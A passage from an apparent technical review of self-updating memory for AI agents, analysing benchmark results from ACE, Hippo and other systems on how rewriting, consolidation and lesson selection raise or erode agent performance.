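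Common lessons may also add less than their frequency suggests, because the agent often already has the advice. Many of IBM's practice episodes produced a lesson about requesting every page of a long list. The standard AppWorld prompt that Zhang, Hu and colleagues reproduce already includes an instruction to do this. An unusual detail of one app is less likely to be in the prompt or in the model's general knowledge.

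Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 90.5 to 94.6, a gain of about seven tasks, when given a 12-rule summary of its own lessons. The team did not test the model with a full set, so it is unclear whether more lessons would have helped further. IBM now keeps all distinct lessons by default and makes compression optional, although weaker models can do worse with the full set than with a selection.

### What ACE's additions protect

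The model in ACE writes only new entries, so a poor response can add a bad entry but can't replace the existing ones with a single paragraph.

When Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran ACE on AppWorld without incremental updates, task-goal completion fell by 8.9 points. Scenario-goal completion fell by twice as much, from 64.3 to 46.4, perhaps because one missing detail can make the agent fail a whole scenario. The paper also reports these losses as 11.7% and 27.8% of the full system's scores.

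Without incremental updates, the agent still scored about 3.5 points above the baseline on both measures, so it had not suffered the kind of damage seen in the Dynamic Cheatsheet run, at least by the time of the test. The comparison doesn't include the playbook's length, so the lower scores could reflect one collapse or many small losses.

The other parts of ACE mattered less. The table gives the average of the completion measures on AppWorld's standard and harder test sets:

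| Version of ACE | Average score |
|---|---|
| No ACE | 42.4 |
| One pass over the training tasks, no separate Reflector | 55.1 |
| One pass, with the Reflector | 56.8 |
| Up to five passes, with the Reflector | 59.4 |

The simplest version achieved 12.7 of the 17.0 points that the full system gained. The Reflector added 1.7 points, and repeated passes added 2.6. Differences this small are uncertain. In a separate test of how often the Reflector should revise its analysis, task-goal completion was 72.6 with five revisions, although the main experiment allowed the same number and reached 76.2. The large effect of incremental updates is less likely to be noise.

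GEPA tests its candidate prompts on separate tasks before accepting them, and this testing took more than two thirds of the input tokens it used for learning on AppWorld. ACE skips this step, which is one reason it used 80.8% fewer input tokens than GEPA in a comparison that limited ACE to one pass. Skipping it also means that a plausible but harmful entry can join ACE's playbook without being tested.

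### Do models prefer long instructions?

Zhang, Hu and colleagues support ACE's design by arguing that people often benefit from concise generalizations, whereas language models do better with long, detailed contexts and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. They did not test people, so their experiments are relevant only to the claim about models.

ACE outperformed GEPA on AppWorld with more detailed guidance, and IBM's comparison of 12 rules with 191 lessons also favoured detail. But neither experiment varied length alone, because the longer texts also contained different lessons that came from a different process.

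Other results suggest that a longer context alone does little to improve performance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V3.1 as many worked training examples as its prompt could hold. With these examples, the model averaged only 46.0 on AppWorld, about the same as the 46.4 from GEPA's prompt and far below ACE's 59.4. On Formula, the financial calculation benchmark, its accuracy was 67.0%, slightly below the 67.5% it reached without them.

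They also varied the maximum length of ACE's playbook on FiNER, the task of labelling financial reports. Accuracy barely changed, from 78.6% with a limit of 10,000 tokens to 78.4% with 50,000 and 78.3% with 100,000. The most useful lessons may fit within 10,000 tokens, or the playbook may never have grown long enough for the higher limits to matter.

When Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded a prompt to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points. A model that can ignore that much padding may also work with a playbook whose entries are mostly irrelevant to the current task. But padding is an easy test because it doesn't contain plausible advice for the wrong situation.

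*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) tests whole playbooks that agents wrote for themselves, and finds that the same design can produce very different results. One playbook raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 74.9% to 97.5%. Others left the agent more than five points below its score with no playbook, a larger gap than the researchers saw between two evaluations of the same playbook. Whether a playbook did harm depended on the run that produced it, as well as on the model and the benchmark. Shortening the playbook did not reliably prevent harm, since a cut-down version still did harm in three of the four settings where the first playbook had.

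## How repeated updates erode a good memory

A memory can also get worse gradually, even when no single update removes most of its content. In experiments focused on this erosion, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that an agent's score first rises as its memory takes in more experience and then falls, sometimes below its score with no memory. Because the experience in several of the tests consisted entirely of perfect purchases or correct solutions, the researchers attribute the decline to the consolidation step.

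### The rise and fall

A WebShop agent scored 0.64 out of 1 with a memory made from 8 examples, but 0.20 with a memory made from 128.

Going over the same purchases again did not improve the lessons either. The eight workflows described earlier, including Workflow 8 with its endless paging, came from a single pass over 128 purchases. After three passes, GPT-5.4-mini had written 16, and Workflow 8 was unchanged. The new ones applied the earlier routines to particular goods, such as shoes, electronics and activewear, without adding a new kind of step or a rule about when to stop.

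On ScienceWorld, the memory's average score declined and was negative by the tenth round, although the model kept consolidating the same episodes and the researchers used the same 44 test cases each time.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that such losses should accelerate. Each summary discards something that later summaries can't restore, and a stored mistake also affects what the agent retrieves for the next summary. But the ScienceWorld losses slowed, with scores falling by about 15 points over nine rounds and by only one point over the next ten. Perhaps little useful information remained in the memory by then.

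The researchers ran the experiment on the ARC-AGI Stream puzzles ten times, so the averages are more reliable. GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of the test puzzles without memory. The table gives its accuracy when it had to consolidate after every 1, 8 or 32 puzzles.

| Puzzles per update | After 100 puzzles | After 200 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| 8 | 38.4 | 52.6 | 47.8 |
| 32 | 56.2 | 50.4 | 59.0 |

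When the agent updated its memory after every puzzle, it lost most of its early advantage. With eight puzzles per update, accuracy rose and then slipped by about as much as it varied between runs. With 32, accuracy dipped but ended at its highest point. The decline was therefore worst with the most frequent updates, and it is not inevitable, at least over 400 puzzles. Under all three schedules, final accuracy was at least as high as without memory.

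### How desk-lamp advice took over

The most detailed evidence of a memory eroding comes from ALFWorld's household chores. GPT-5.4 first condensed 768 successful episodes into ten lessons in a single call. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, then updated the memory 200 times. For each update, it read six more episodes, one for each type of chore, and rewrote the whole memory, which could hold up to 50 lessons. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 attempted the same 48 chores using copies of the memory saved during this process.

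| Model | Wins without memory | Most wins with memory | Wins after 200 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15 | 35, after 20 updates | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 | 35, after 20 updates | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19 | 41, before any updates | 22 |

The drop from 41 wins to 22 is far too large to be chance. The remaining leads over no memory are only zero, one and three wins, so the memory may have become worthless for all three models.

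After 20 updates, the memory held 42 lessons on different topics. One was that cooling and cleaning take fewer steps than heating. Another was to move two objects one at a time unless the agent could carry both.

After 200 updates, the memory held 38 lessons, and 21 of them included an instruction to always light the target with the desk lamp while planning and fetching. The lamp matters only in the 8 of 48 chores that involve examining an object by its light. The repeated advice had lost that condition, so an agent that followed it could look for a lamp before washing a plate. Fifteen lessons repeated advice to carry two objects in one trip, and two lessons were identical. The memory no longer contained the explanation of how cooling differs from heating.

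Zhang, Lin and colleagues say that the 50-lesson limit pushed out the useful advice to make room for the repetitions. The limit may have mattered earlier in the run, but by the end the memory had room for 12 more lessons.

GPT-5.4 wrote the original ten lessons, but GPT-5-nano did all the rewriting, so some of the decline may come from the weaker model rather than from repeated updates. GPT-5-nano could still improve the lessons, since two of the three agents did best after its first 20 updates. Only a run in which GPT-5.4 made all 200 updates would show how much of the decline a stronger model could avoid.

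### Which part of an update does the damage

An update could harm a memory in three ways. The model may lose information when it first turns an episode into a lesson. Its existing lessons may distort how it interprets new episodes. For example, suppose the kitchen robot believes that all food should go in a ceramic dish before heating. If a dish then cracks on the stove, the robot may blame poor-quality ceramic and keep the rule. Finally, the model may damage old lessons by rewording them.

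To separate these effects, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and varied only what it could see or do at each update. It had to consolidate its memory after every puzzle. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| What the model can do | After 100 puzzles | After 200 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons (the default) | 51.8 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
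| Add lessons, with the old ones in view | 48.0 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones in view | 62.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 72.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

When the agent kept the raw solutions instead of lessons, it scored 76.6%.

The fairest test of rewriting compares the default with a version that can add and delete lessons but not rewrite them, since nothing else differs. Banning rewrites raised the final score by 20.8 points. The version that could only add lessons beat the default by just 6.8 points, but it had also lost the ability to delete, which added 14 points.

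Hiding the old lessons raised the score by 20.0 points, only 0.8 less than banning rewrites did. The researchers call in-place rewriting the most damaging single step, but that difference is too small to support the ranking. The scores for the three restricted versions appear to come from single runs on 50 test puzzles, where each puzzle counts for two points.

The columns for earlier points in the run suggest a clearer difference, since the score fell over time only in the default version and stayed roughly level in the three versions without rewriting. Rewriting therefore seems to have caused the gradual decline, whereas old lessons had already lowered the score by the hundredth puzzle.

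It is less clear how much the model loses when it first writes a lesson. The best version scored 6.6 points lower than the raw solutions, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to the first compression. But those raw solutions were code. When the agent kept its raw records in ordinary language, it scored 70.4%, almost the same as the 70.0% it scored with separately written lessons. The 6.6-point gap may therefore come from describing code in words rather than from generalizing.

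With eight puzzles per update, banning rewrites still helped. The version that could add and delete ended at 66.0%, compared with 47.8% for the default. But hiding the old lessons now lowered the score after 100 puzzles from 60.0% to 52.0%. The researchers explain that 400 puzzles require only 50 updates at this rate, so mistakes have fewer chances to build on each other, while the model still benefits from seeing where new material belongs. Hiding the old lessons is also impractical because the model can't avoid duplicating them. It wrote nearly five times as many entries, which eventually no longer fit in its prompt.

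A model that can add and delete lessons could effectively rewrite one by deleting it and adding a reworded copy. The scores suggest that GPT-5.4 seldom did this, or that it wrote better lessons when it started from scratch.

### Nineteen puzzles the model had already solved

The paper's best-known result concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The researchers gave the model correct solutions to these puzzles, had it write a memory from them, and tested it on the same puzzles again. The model solved 18 of the 19 when it had consolidated all the solutions together, but only 10 when it had consolidated them bit by bit.

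The paper is inconsistent about this figure. The abstract says GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but an appendix describes a fall from 100% to 54%, which would mean it failed on 46%. Another passage also gives about 46% as the share that became unsolvable. Ten successes out of 19 mean a failure rate of 47%, so the abstract appears to give the success rate as the failure rate.

A more serious problem is that the starting point of 100% may partly reflect luck, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had solved.

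The wider set of 33 puzzles, on which GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, gives an idea of how large this effect could be. It includes every puzzle that the model had solved in at least half of its ten runs. If the original 19 were about as difficult, the expected number of successes on a second attempt without memory would be

$$0.585 \times 19 \approx 11$$

GPT-5.4 solved 10 with the memory. Nearly all of the headline fall could therefore have happened without it.

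The 19 may have been easier than the rest. But if they are among the 33 and the model had solved all of them every time, it would have averaged at least 79% on the whole set, even if it had solved the other 14 only half the time. So the model can't reliably score 100% on those 19.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) uses a stricter rule and still finds many failures of this kind. It examines tasks that an agent solved in all three runs without memory and then failed with memory. A language-model judge compared the failed and successful runs and found no link to memory in 171 of 355 cases (48%). It linked the rest to memory, most often because the agent had followed a wrong lesson.

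This objection doesn't apply to all of the puzzle evidence. The batched and bit-by-bit memories came from the same 19 puzzles, so choosing lucky successes can't explain the difference between them. Over ten repetitions, the batched memory averaged 70.0% and the bit-by-bit memory averaged 55.8%. The 14-point gap is much smaller than the eight puzzles in the first run suggested, but well beyond what chance would produce.

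The results for the 33 puzzles are stronger still:

| Memory | Average accuracy in one run | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 |
| After one pass of updates | 55.1 | 22 |
| After ten passes | 38.5 | 20 |

The average barely moved after one pass, but it had fallen by 20 points after ten, almost four times the usual variation between runs. After ten passes, 13 puzzles also went unsolved ten times in a row, as the last column shows. This is hard to attribute to bad luck, because a puzzle that the model solves half the time has a chance of only $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, of going unsolved that many times in a row.

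In one run, GPT-5.4 went through a pool of 19 puzzles ten times and updated its memory 190 times. The final memory, which the researchers published, contained a single strategy, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside. The researchers then tested the model on a puzzle that only required erasing one colour. It wrote a correct eight-line program without the memory, but when given the memory it treated that colour as a frame, produced an empty grid, and failed all ten tests.

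When the prompt optimizer GEPA led the agent to distrust its eroded memory, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. That is close to the 70.0% from consolidating everything together, so a large part of the loss came from the agent following bad lessons, and it kept much of its own ability when it ignored them.

### Seven memory systems

Zhang, Lin and colleagues next tested whether the decline was specific to their own methods by running seven published systems with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5. Three of the systems appeared earlier in this report, and the other four are LangMem, Mem0, Letta and ProPlay. The table shows how many percentage points each system's score at step 400 was below its best score.

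| System | AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | AppWorld, Sonnet 5 | WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini | WebShop, Sonnet 5 | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 14 | 10 | 21.1 | 0 | 20 |
| Mem0 | 6 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.6 | 10 |
| ProPlay | 24 | 6 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| ACE | 50 | 10 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 14 | 4 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Letta | 12 | 12 | 8.5 | 0.9 | 14 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 20 | 14 | 16.0 | 5.0 | Ran out of space |

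Every system declined in at least one setting. ProPlay never reached a useful score on ScienceWorld, so its zero there is not a success.

Measuring from the best score exaggerates the decline. Suppose a memory's true value never changes, but researchers test it at eight points and the results vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of the eight will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations too high, so the measure will show a decline of

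$$1.4 \times 4 \approx 6$$

points where there is none. About a third of the figures in the table are no larger than that, including most of those for Sonnet 5 on WebShop. ACE's fall of 50 points and ProPlay's of 24 need a different explanation.

In-place rewriting can't explain the erosion in ACE. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which also tests ACE, notes that ACE's current code only appends entries and does not effectively prune or consolidate them. The paper therefore caps the playbook at 100 entries in its own tests.

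*DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports a similar decline in an ACE agent that could only add lessons. Over 1,000 training steps on FiNER, the agent's accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps and then fell to 6.85%, by which time its playbook had 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. Much of the decline came from failures to answer in the required form, as the share of samples with no usable answer rose from 17.6% to 71.8%. The agent had apparently lost track of its instructions among the lessons, which is a different problem from relying on a false lesson.

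*Hippo* also found its rise and fall in a memory that only accumulated lessons. Contrary to Zhang, Lin and colleagues, it attributes the fall to too little consolidation, which left flawed and contradictory lessons in the store for the agent to keep retrieving. Both diagnoses can be right, because a model that keeps rewriting its memory can add new mistakes, while one that only adds lessons never removes the old ones. But the results from *DeepEdu-F* and *Hippo* confirm only the rise and fall, not the claim that rewriting causes it.

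### Agents that manage their own memory

A fixed update procedure might handicap a capable model. The researchers therefore ran four models in OpenCode, a general coding agent that let each model choose which memory entries to inspect, revise or delete. Each model used its maximum reasoning budget. The table gives the number of ARC-AGI Stream puzzles solved out of 50.

| Model | Without memory | Best score | Updates at best score | After 400 updates |
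|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 32 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 64 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 64 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 128 | 9 |

All four peaked early and then declined. Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out that GLM ended where it had started and that DeepSeek ended below its score without memory. By their figures, GPT-5.5 also ended below its score without memory, by five puzzles. Its best score was only one puzzle above that baseline, so there is hardly any evidence that it rose first.

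Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain, and GLM's rise from 11 to 22 shows how useful a memory can be if the updates stop in time. An operator who tested saved versions of the memory could have kept the best one, though its advantage might shrink on new puzzles for the reason given above.

### Are long prompts to blame?

A growing memory lengthens the prompt, and language models can lose accuracy when their prompts become very long. To test this explanation, the researchers added hundreds or thousands of other puzzles to the prompt, with or without their solutions, and ran each condition ten times.

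| Model | Padding | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt | Accuracy, shorter | Accuracy, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Puzzles only | 99,000 tokens | 791,000 tokens | 44.2 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Puzzles only | 99,000 | 791,000 | 28.2 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | With solutions | 251,000 | 733,000 | 61.0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | With solutions | 251,000 | 733,000 | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | With solutions | 251,000 | 733,000 | 87.6 | 86.0 |

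None of the declines was statistically significant. However, even the shorter prompts were very long, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of going from a short prompt to a long one. GPT-5.4 scored 28.2% with 99,000 tokens of unsolved puzzles, but 38.6% without memory in the main experiment. If the test puzzles were comparable, the first 99,000 tokens lowered the score more than the next 692,000 did.

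The household memory is better evidence that length alone does not explain the drop in scores. It held a similar number of lessons when the smaller models scored highest with it (42) and at the end (38).

### Forgetting or distortion

When a neural network is trained on new tasks, the changes to its weights can destroy what it learned about old ones, a well-known problem called catastrophic forgetting. Engineers usually counter this by mixing old examples into the training or by limiting how much the weights can change. An agent's weights stay fixed while it updates its memory, but new lessons could still overwrite old ones in a similar way.

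Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that erosion is a different problem from forgetting. Their best argument is that it happens even when the tasks stay the same. In the test on 33 puzzles, the model went over the same material in every pass. Rehearsal like this normally prevents forgetting, but the model's memory was still worse after ten passes than after one.

They also note that mixing old and new tasks usually reduces forgetting in neural networks, whereas a memory built from mixed household chores worked less well than separate memories for each type of chore. They found that consolidating everything at once works better than consolidating it in stages, but this doesn't distinguish the two problems, because a neural network also tends to do better when it trains on all its tasks together.

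Finally, the researchers argue that an eroded memory contains false statements as well as gaps. In one run, they showed GPT-5.4 failed attempts alongside successful ones, hoping that it would remove bad lessons. Instead, it wrote two lessons about objects shaped like written characters, in which some strokes had to move to one side, although no puzzle worked this way. They traced the idea to a line in several failed programs that erased the leftmost cell of a row. The model had mistaken this line for a deliberate rule.

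Ordinary forgetting probably occurs too. In another of their experiments, a single switch from one kind of puzzle to another overwrote part of what the agent had learned. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) measures this effect directly and finds it much milder. After agents updated their memories on new tasks, their average score on the old ones fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. When the system protected useful, well-supported memories and compressed the others first, the average was 83.3%.

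#### Bartlett's retold stories

The researchers also compare erosion to a process that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described in *Remembering* (1932). Bartlett had English readers study a Native American folk tale and retell it from memory, often several times over long intervals. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. They dropped details that seemed strange to them or replaced them with familiar ones, so canoes could become boats. He also passed stories along a chain of people, each working from the previous person's version.

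The chain is the closer parallel, because a model carries nothing from one update to the next except the text in the memory. The puzzle lesson lost its distinctive detail much as Bartlett's stories did, going from "max size" to an unnamed numeric attribute.

But his readers could not check the story again, whereas GPT-5-nano was given six new episodes before every rewrite of the household memory and still lost useful details. The desk-lamp advice also fits the comparison poorly, because it was a peculiar detail that applied to one kind of chore, yet it spread through the memory instead of fading.

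### Contrary results

Several other groups found that memory kept helping. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) gave agents increasing amounts of initial memory from the benchmark they would be tested on. Most of the benefit came from the first small portion, and further additions helped less and less, but the score did not fall as it had on WebShop. *SEAGym* (2026) tested ACE over five passes and found that it could improve performance by carrying useful procedures to later tasks. However, the lessons often did not cover everything the checker required. In one case, the agent checked that the file it had made worked but missed a requirement about what should be left on the disk. Five passes may also be too few to reveal a slower decline.

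A fact, such as a user's preference, may survive a rewrite more easily than a procedure with several conditions. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) studied an agent that had to remember facts about a user across several conversations. With a clean rewriting step, the agent answered 71% of questions that drew on more than one conversation, compared with none without rewriting. It also acted on 64% of the facts in tasks similar to the earlier ones, compared with 8% without rewriting. When the researchers deliberately corrupted details during rewriting, the agent answered fewer questions, down to 45% at the highest rate of corruption.

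*Use and Disuse* (2026) describes a memory in which advice about desk lamps developed well. The lesson began as one concrete operation in ALFWorld. Chores with different objects then supported it, and later versions no longer listed those objects. Over the same period, the memory gradually lost details of ordinary episodes, such as where a remote control had gone. Consolidation should work this way, but the example comes from a single run, and a lesson that reads well may not improve the agent's score.

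Distilled lessons can also work better than raw records. In *EvoHarnessBench*, an agent with structured memory passed more tasks than one that reread its trajectories. The tools in that benchmark change, so old trajectories may contain more commands that no longer work. Raw records suit ARC-AGI Stream better because a correct program for one puzzle often needs only small changes to solve another from the same family.

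Better consolidation would not fix every memory. *Memory Contagion* (2026) tested agents whose past episodes contained biased judgments. The bias carried over to later behaviour even when the researchers made consolidation perfect, and they could detect it when only 20% of the memories were biased. These episodes were flawed from the start, unlike the good episodes that Zhang, Lin and colleagues had shown can turn into bad lessons.

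*Hippo* provides the strongest evidence that a model can consolidate lessons without degrading them. Its model compares each new lesson with related ones, then adds and deletes entries but does not rewrite them, similar to the version of the puzzle experiment that allowed only additions and deletions. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 64.2% without memory to 72.9% on WebArena, the benchmark of website tasks, and from 81.5% to 88.5% on a benchmark of software repairs. *Hippo* also learns from several attempts at each task, so its update method may account for only part of the gain.

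## How the choice and number of lessons affect the agent

Even sound lessons can lower an agent's score if the agent reads too many of them or reads lessons from a different kind of task. The last chance to prevent this comes just before the agent starts work, when a program chooses which stored lessons to put in the prompt.

### Ways of delivering lessons

The simplest method is to give the agent every lesson, as ExpeL does with its list and ACE with its playbook. This leaves out no relevant lesson, but the agent also rereads the irrelevant ones at every step. IBM's DeepSeek agent used 78% more tokens per task with all 191 of its lessons than with none.

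An agent can receive a fixed core of lessons, such as IBM's high-support lessons, for every task. This shorter list saves space but leaves out rare lessons.

Retrieval picks lessons for each task separately. A program turns the new task and the source task of each lesson into embeddings $u$ and $v$, then compares them by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The agent receives the lessons with the highest values. When Jayaram and colleagues add retrieved lessons to their core, they drop duplicates so copies of the same advice can't fill all the available places.

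A task may be worded like the one that produced a lesson without meeting the lesson's conditions. A program that compares texts can fail to distinguish a stove from a microwave, as ACE's check for duplicates can, and so give the kitchen robot its ceramic-dish lesson for the wrong task. It can also miss a task where the lesson would help, such as microwaving frozen peas in a foil tray, if the wording differs too much from the original lasagne task.

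The IBM team found that lessons more similar to the task did not help more on AppWorld. The average similarity between a task and its retrieved lessons was 0.463 for tasks that improved with memory and 0.468 for tasks that got worse. But results also varied between identical runs, so many of these tasks probably improved or got worse by chance, which could hide a modest benefit from similarity.

### How many lessons each model can use

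The IBM team had each model write its own lessons and then gave it all of them. The table shows task-goal completion on AppWorld.

| Model | No memory | All lessons | Number of lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 207 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 191 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4 | 64.6 | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 | 199 |

The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with fewer lessons than with the full set. It scored 53.6 with a fixed core of 24 lessons and 55.4, averaged over two runs, with about 29 (the core plus some retrieved lessons). The core plus retrieved lessons beat the full set by about seven tasks, slightly more than the five that the team treats as noise. They beat the core alone by only three, so there is little evidence that retrieval helped beyond the benefit of a short list.

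DeepSeek scored higher with each larger set, from the 12-rule summary to all 191 lessons. With a set of 19, it scored 83.9. Some of the increases between sets are within the noise, but the total increase of 16 tasks is not.

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model. Their results support testing the amount for each model, but don't show that weaker models always need less. Since gpt-oss-120b wrote its own lessons, the extra ones may have been worse than DeepSeek's. Giving it DeepSeek's lessons would help separate the two explanations. gpt-oss-120b also did about as well with an entire ACE playbook as with the 29 selected lessons, though it used 777,000 tokens per task instead of 116,000.

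A model's score without memory also does not predict how much it will gain. Gemma started well above gpt-oss-120b but hardly improved. The team describes GLM-5 as saturated, meaning it had no room left to benefit, yet the related GLM-5.3-Flash, in another IBM agent, improved from 87.8 to 93.2 with all 164 of its lessons and only to 88.4 with a core of 29. These figures are averages of two runs.

Another source of error is that the team compared different amounts of memory on the test tasks themselves, because it had used the other tasks to collect lessons. The best score is therefore likely to be partly luck. This problem doesn't affect the results with all lessons, since the team had decided in advance to run that version.

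### From household chores to science experiments

Retrieval becomes harder when the lessons come from another kind of task. In an early test, ExpeL applied lessons from HotpotQA questions to FEVER, a benchmark in which the agent checks claims against Wikipedia. A language model first adapted the lessons to the new task using a few examples. The success rate was 63% without the lessons, 70% with them, and 65% when the model adapted them without examples.

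In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ExpeL on 100 FEVER claims after it had learned from ten environments, including HotpotQA. GPT-4o-mini got 40 right without memory and 41 with ExpeL, while DeepSeek-V3.2-exp fell from 39 without memory to 32 with ExpeL. The wider mixture of lessons may explain why the original gain did not recur.

*Use and Disuse* tests the same move from HotpotQA to FEVER and a larger one from ALFWorld chores to ScienceWorld experiments. In the frozen test, the agent starts every new task with the same memory from the old domain. In the sequential test, it keeps learning in the new domain, starting once with the old memory and once with an empty one. The table gives frozen scores in percent and how many points higher or lower the sequential score was with the old memory than with an empty one. Hippocam is the paper's own system.

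| System | ScienceWorld, frozen | ScienceWorld, change | FEVER, frozen | FEVER, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 48.8 | – | 59.3 | – |
| HiAgent | 42.7 | +0.1 | 61.8 | −5.8 |
| Mem0 | 51.7 | −28.1 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| A-Mem | 42.1 | −8.0 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| Letta | 40.8 | −4.8 | 59.9 | −9.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 53.3 | −11.2 | 55.8 | −2.1 |
| ACE | 62.7 | +14.0 | 57.9 | +2.0 |
| Hippocam | 78.9 | +19.2 | 61.8 | +6.0 |

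Household experience can help with science experiments, as it did for ACE and Hippocam in both tests. But three of the seven systems scored below the no-memory baseline in the frozen test, and four learned science tasks less well when they started with household memories. Mem0's household memories did no harm by themselves, but it scored 22.6 when it added science experience to them, compared with 50.7 when it started with an empty store. It may have retrieved the wrong memories from the mixture.

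On FEVER, every frozen score was within four points of the baseline. Most errors were on claims with too little evidence to settle them, and experience with HotpotQA apparently helped little with those. Hippocam's six-point gain fell to two points with a different method of extracting its answers. All these results come from single runs, and the sequential ScienceWorld comparisons for Mem0 and ReasoningBank cover fewer tasks than the others.

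### What helps and harms coding agents

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, examined which kinds of lesson transfer between coding tasks. They used six benchmarks, ranging from short programming puzzles to machine-learning research. For each benchmark, GPT-5-mini could retrieve three memories, all of them from the other five. The researchers stored the same experience in four formats:

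- Trajectories contain the agent's commands and their results.
- Workflows contain only the commands that seem reusable.
- Summaries describe what the agent did and why it succeeded or failed.
- Insights give general advice without naming files or other details.

A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The reported percentages correspond to the following counts out of 491 tasks:

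| Memory | Tasks solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 257 | – |
| Trajectories | 262 | 5 |
| Workflows | 264 | 7 |
| Summaries | 268 | 11 |
| Insights | 275 | 18 |

More abstract formats helped more, although the differences between neighbouring formats were small. Insights added 3.7 percentage points overall. Trajectories also raised the total, but with them the agent solved 24 of 89 command-line tasks, down from 28. On three of the benchmarks, insights added 4.6 points with three attempts but 2.8 points with one.

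GPT-5 reviewed the tasks that the agent had solved with insights but not without them. It attributed most of these successes to better working habits, such as inspecting files before editing them, respecting the required output format and testing each change. It attributed only 5.5% of the benefit to algorithms. In one case, an insight from a programming puzzle advised writing quick tests, and the agent did so while repairing Django, a large web framework. Some of the other successes may have been luck, and GPT-5 could still have found a plausible explanation for them.

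General advice to test a change before submitting it can succeed where overgeneralized lessons do harm, because testing is useful in nearly every coding task and the advice therefore omits few conditions. The researchers also compared insights whose original task a language model could easily guess with insights that revealed little about their original task. The agent averaged 52.3% with the first group and 53.4% with the second, a difference too small to show that abstraction itself helped.

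Kim and colleagues found three common patterns in the tasks that the agent solved only without memory:

- The agent relied on a memory that looked similar but had a different underlying problem, and began with false assumptions.
- Advice about testing gave the agent confidence in superficial tests of its own, so it missed part of the specification.
- The agent followed a procedure that had worked elsewhere even though the new task required something different. For example, it applied a routine for writing files in the language R to a C++ project.

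Advice to test one's work therefore appears among both the benefits and the harms. Even when the advice is good, the agent still has to work out what the new task requires it to test.

Having a language model choose or rewrite the insights helped less than retrieving them by similarity alone. On three benchmarks with 290 tasks in total, the agent solved 174 without memory and 187 with the three most similar insights. It solved 178 when a language model chose the best three of 20 candidates, and 181 when a model rewrote the retrieved insights to suit the task. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can't easily predict at the start of a long task what knowledge the agent will need later.

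Qiu and colleagues saw a similar result with Synapse, a system that retrieves trajectories. Its average score across several environments fell from 39.2 to 37.3 after they added a program to rerank the retrieved trajectories. They think the program was good at matching questions to documents but not at identifying trajectories that follow the same procedure.

### Five memory systems below the baseline

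*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares its system with five others on 301 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires research, reasoning and tool use. Each system's memory was fixed during the test. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| System | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 48.17 | 27.57 |
| AgentKB | 46.51 | 28.90 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.18 | 26.91 |
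| ExpGraph | 47.51 | 27.24 |
| Mem0 | 44.85 | 25.91 |
| LightMem | 41.86 | 21.59 |
| XferAgent | 52.16 | 29.57 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, all five competing systems scored below the baseline, by margins ranging from 2 questions for ExpGraph to 19 for LightMem. With Qwen, AgentKB scored above the baseline and the other four scored below it. Because the researchers compared all five systems with the same baseline score, a lucky baseline run would make every system look worse.

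A separate test on 45 questions suggests that chance can have a large effect on accuracy. The researchers changed two settings that turned out not to affect which memories the agent received, but accuracy still varied between 46.7% and 57.8%, a difference of five questions. The smaller losses on GAIA could therefore easily be noise, though LightMem did much worse than the baseline with both models.

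The five systems were also not designed for exactly this test, and the researchers had to adapt four of them to share memories between agents. On ALFWorld, AgentKB and ExpGraph both scored 88.3%, compared with 84.7% without memory. The GAIA results therefore do not show that these systems are useless in general.

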